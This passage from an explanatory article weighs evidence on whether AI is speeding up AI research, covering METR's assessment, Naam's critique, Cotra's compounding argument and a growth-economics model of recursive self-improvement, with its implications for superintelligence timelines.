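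Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Naam points out that this would not explain the whole 33-fold gap. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

The best reply is that 80% success is the wrong standard for this purpose. It suits tasks where failure does serious harm or is hard to notice. When work is easy to check, an agent that completes nearly half of its three-hour tasks saves a good deal of time, as the table shows. OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly at lower success rates. They completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they can do 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless a change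 in the mix of tasks caused the rise. At METR's pace of one doubling every four months, it would have grown to 3.4 times its March level.

Naam has good support for his claim that nobody should read a nine-hour benchmark result as nine hours of real research. His data are much weaker evidence against a doubling at Anthropic, because that requires agents to save time on many small jobs and could happen even if they almost never finish a long one. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has published so little, and he calls its redactions irresponsible.

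### Cotra on compounding

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws on METR's assessment to argue that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

First, a model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods, and researchers improve only the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing still contributes one, the methods must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for causes other than AI.

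The next step concerns experiments. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so extra labour alone brings diminishing gains. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(labour × experimental computing).

With the computing unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

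The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be about ten times as productive, as if each lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that staff reported a similar figure, about 12.

If AI already helps this much, the models it helps to build will help more. 80,000 Hours describes a possible course in which two years' worth of progress takes one year now, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The periods after the first total less than 12 months however many there are (6 + 3 + 1½ + …), so a simple extrapolation can arrive at superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra presents that timeline as the naive extrapolation if acceleration compounds.

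The weakest part of the argument is how strongly each step magnifies uncertainty in the number it starts from. With methods and computing contributing equally, an overall speed-up of *m* requires the methods to improve 2*m* − 1 times as fast, and labour to rise by the square of that:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Improvement in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low end of METR's range | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
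| 1.4, on Ord's reading | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 2, METR's central estimate | 3 | 9 times |
| 3, the high end | 5 | 25 times |

The match with the employees' 12 gives little support, because METR had good reasons to distrust those answers. The result also depends heavily on how long each round takes. If every further two years' worth of progress took 80% as long as the last, instead of half as long, the later rounds would add up to four years. If each round took longer than the last, the total would grow without limit and the calculation would give no date.

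Cotra's side can answer that METR found no shortage of computing, data or ideas likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind several times on this question as it learned more, says it is not confident in the answer, and could not publish the analysis. The report did persuade some people who had expected otherwise, including Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher. He had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and now says the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely.

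### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

The argument over compounding turns on whether better AI speeds up research by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of this question in METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A standard equation from the economics of growth shows what the answer depends on. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the effort that goes into improving it. Then

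growth rate of *S* = constant × *E*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*).

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. If people do all the research, *E* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research effort from the same chips. Then *E* grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress keeps accelerating if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slows if *λ* is smaller.

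The need for experiments can reverse the result. With invented values of *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, the exponent is +0.4 if only labour matters, and each doubling of efficiency takes 24% less time than the one before. If experimental computing matters as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, and the supply of chips is fixed, *E* grows only with the square root of *S*. The exponent falls to −0.1, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. So the formula that implies a huge gain in researchers' productivity also implies that the gain is harder to compound. More chips would help, but a company has to buy them and wait for data centres to be built.

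Nobody knows *λ* and *β* for frontier AI. In the nanoGPT contest, each 1% improvement took people about the same amount of labour while the record time halved, which would put *β* close to zero over that stretch. But nanoGPT contributors could borrow ideas from the whole field, and the leading companies have fewer places to borrow from. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check that.

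The equation also overstates AI's role by assuming that it supplies all the effort. As long as people provide most of the core ideas, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, better software does not increase research proportionally. The conversations with Codex behind GPT-6.2 Astra may be an early sign that this is changing. One OpenAI researcher, asked whether people would keep their advantage in judging ideas, had no confidence that they would.

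Scores from a few more models should help show which explanation is right. If AI gave Anthropic a single boost, its scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate, or their growth should slow back towards the old rate as improvements get harder to find. If the loop sustains itself, growth should speed up again without a matching rise in computing. METR reports signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, but a few months of scores from one company are not enough to distinguish a second change of pace from one unusually good model.
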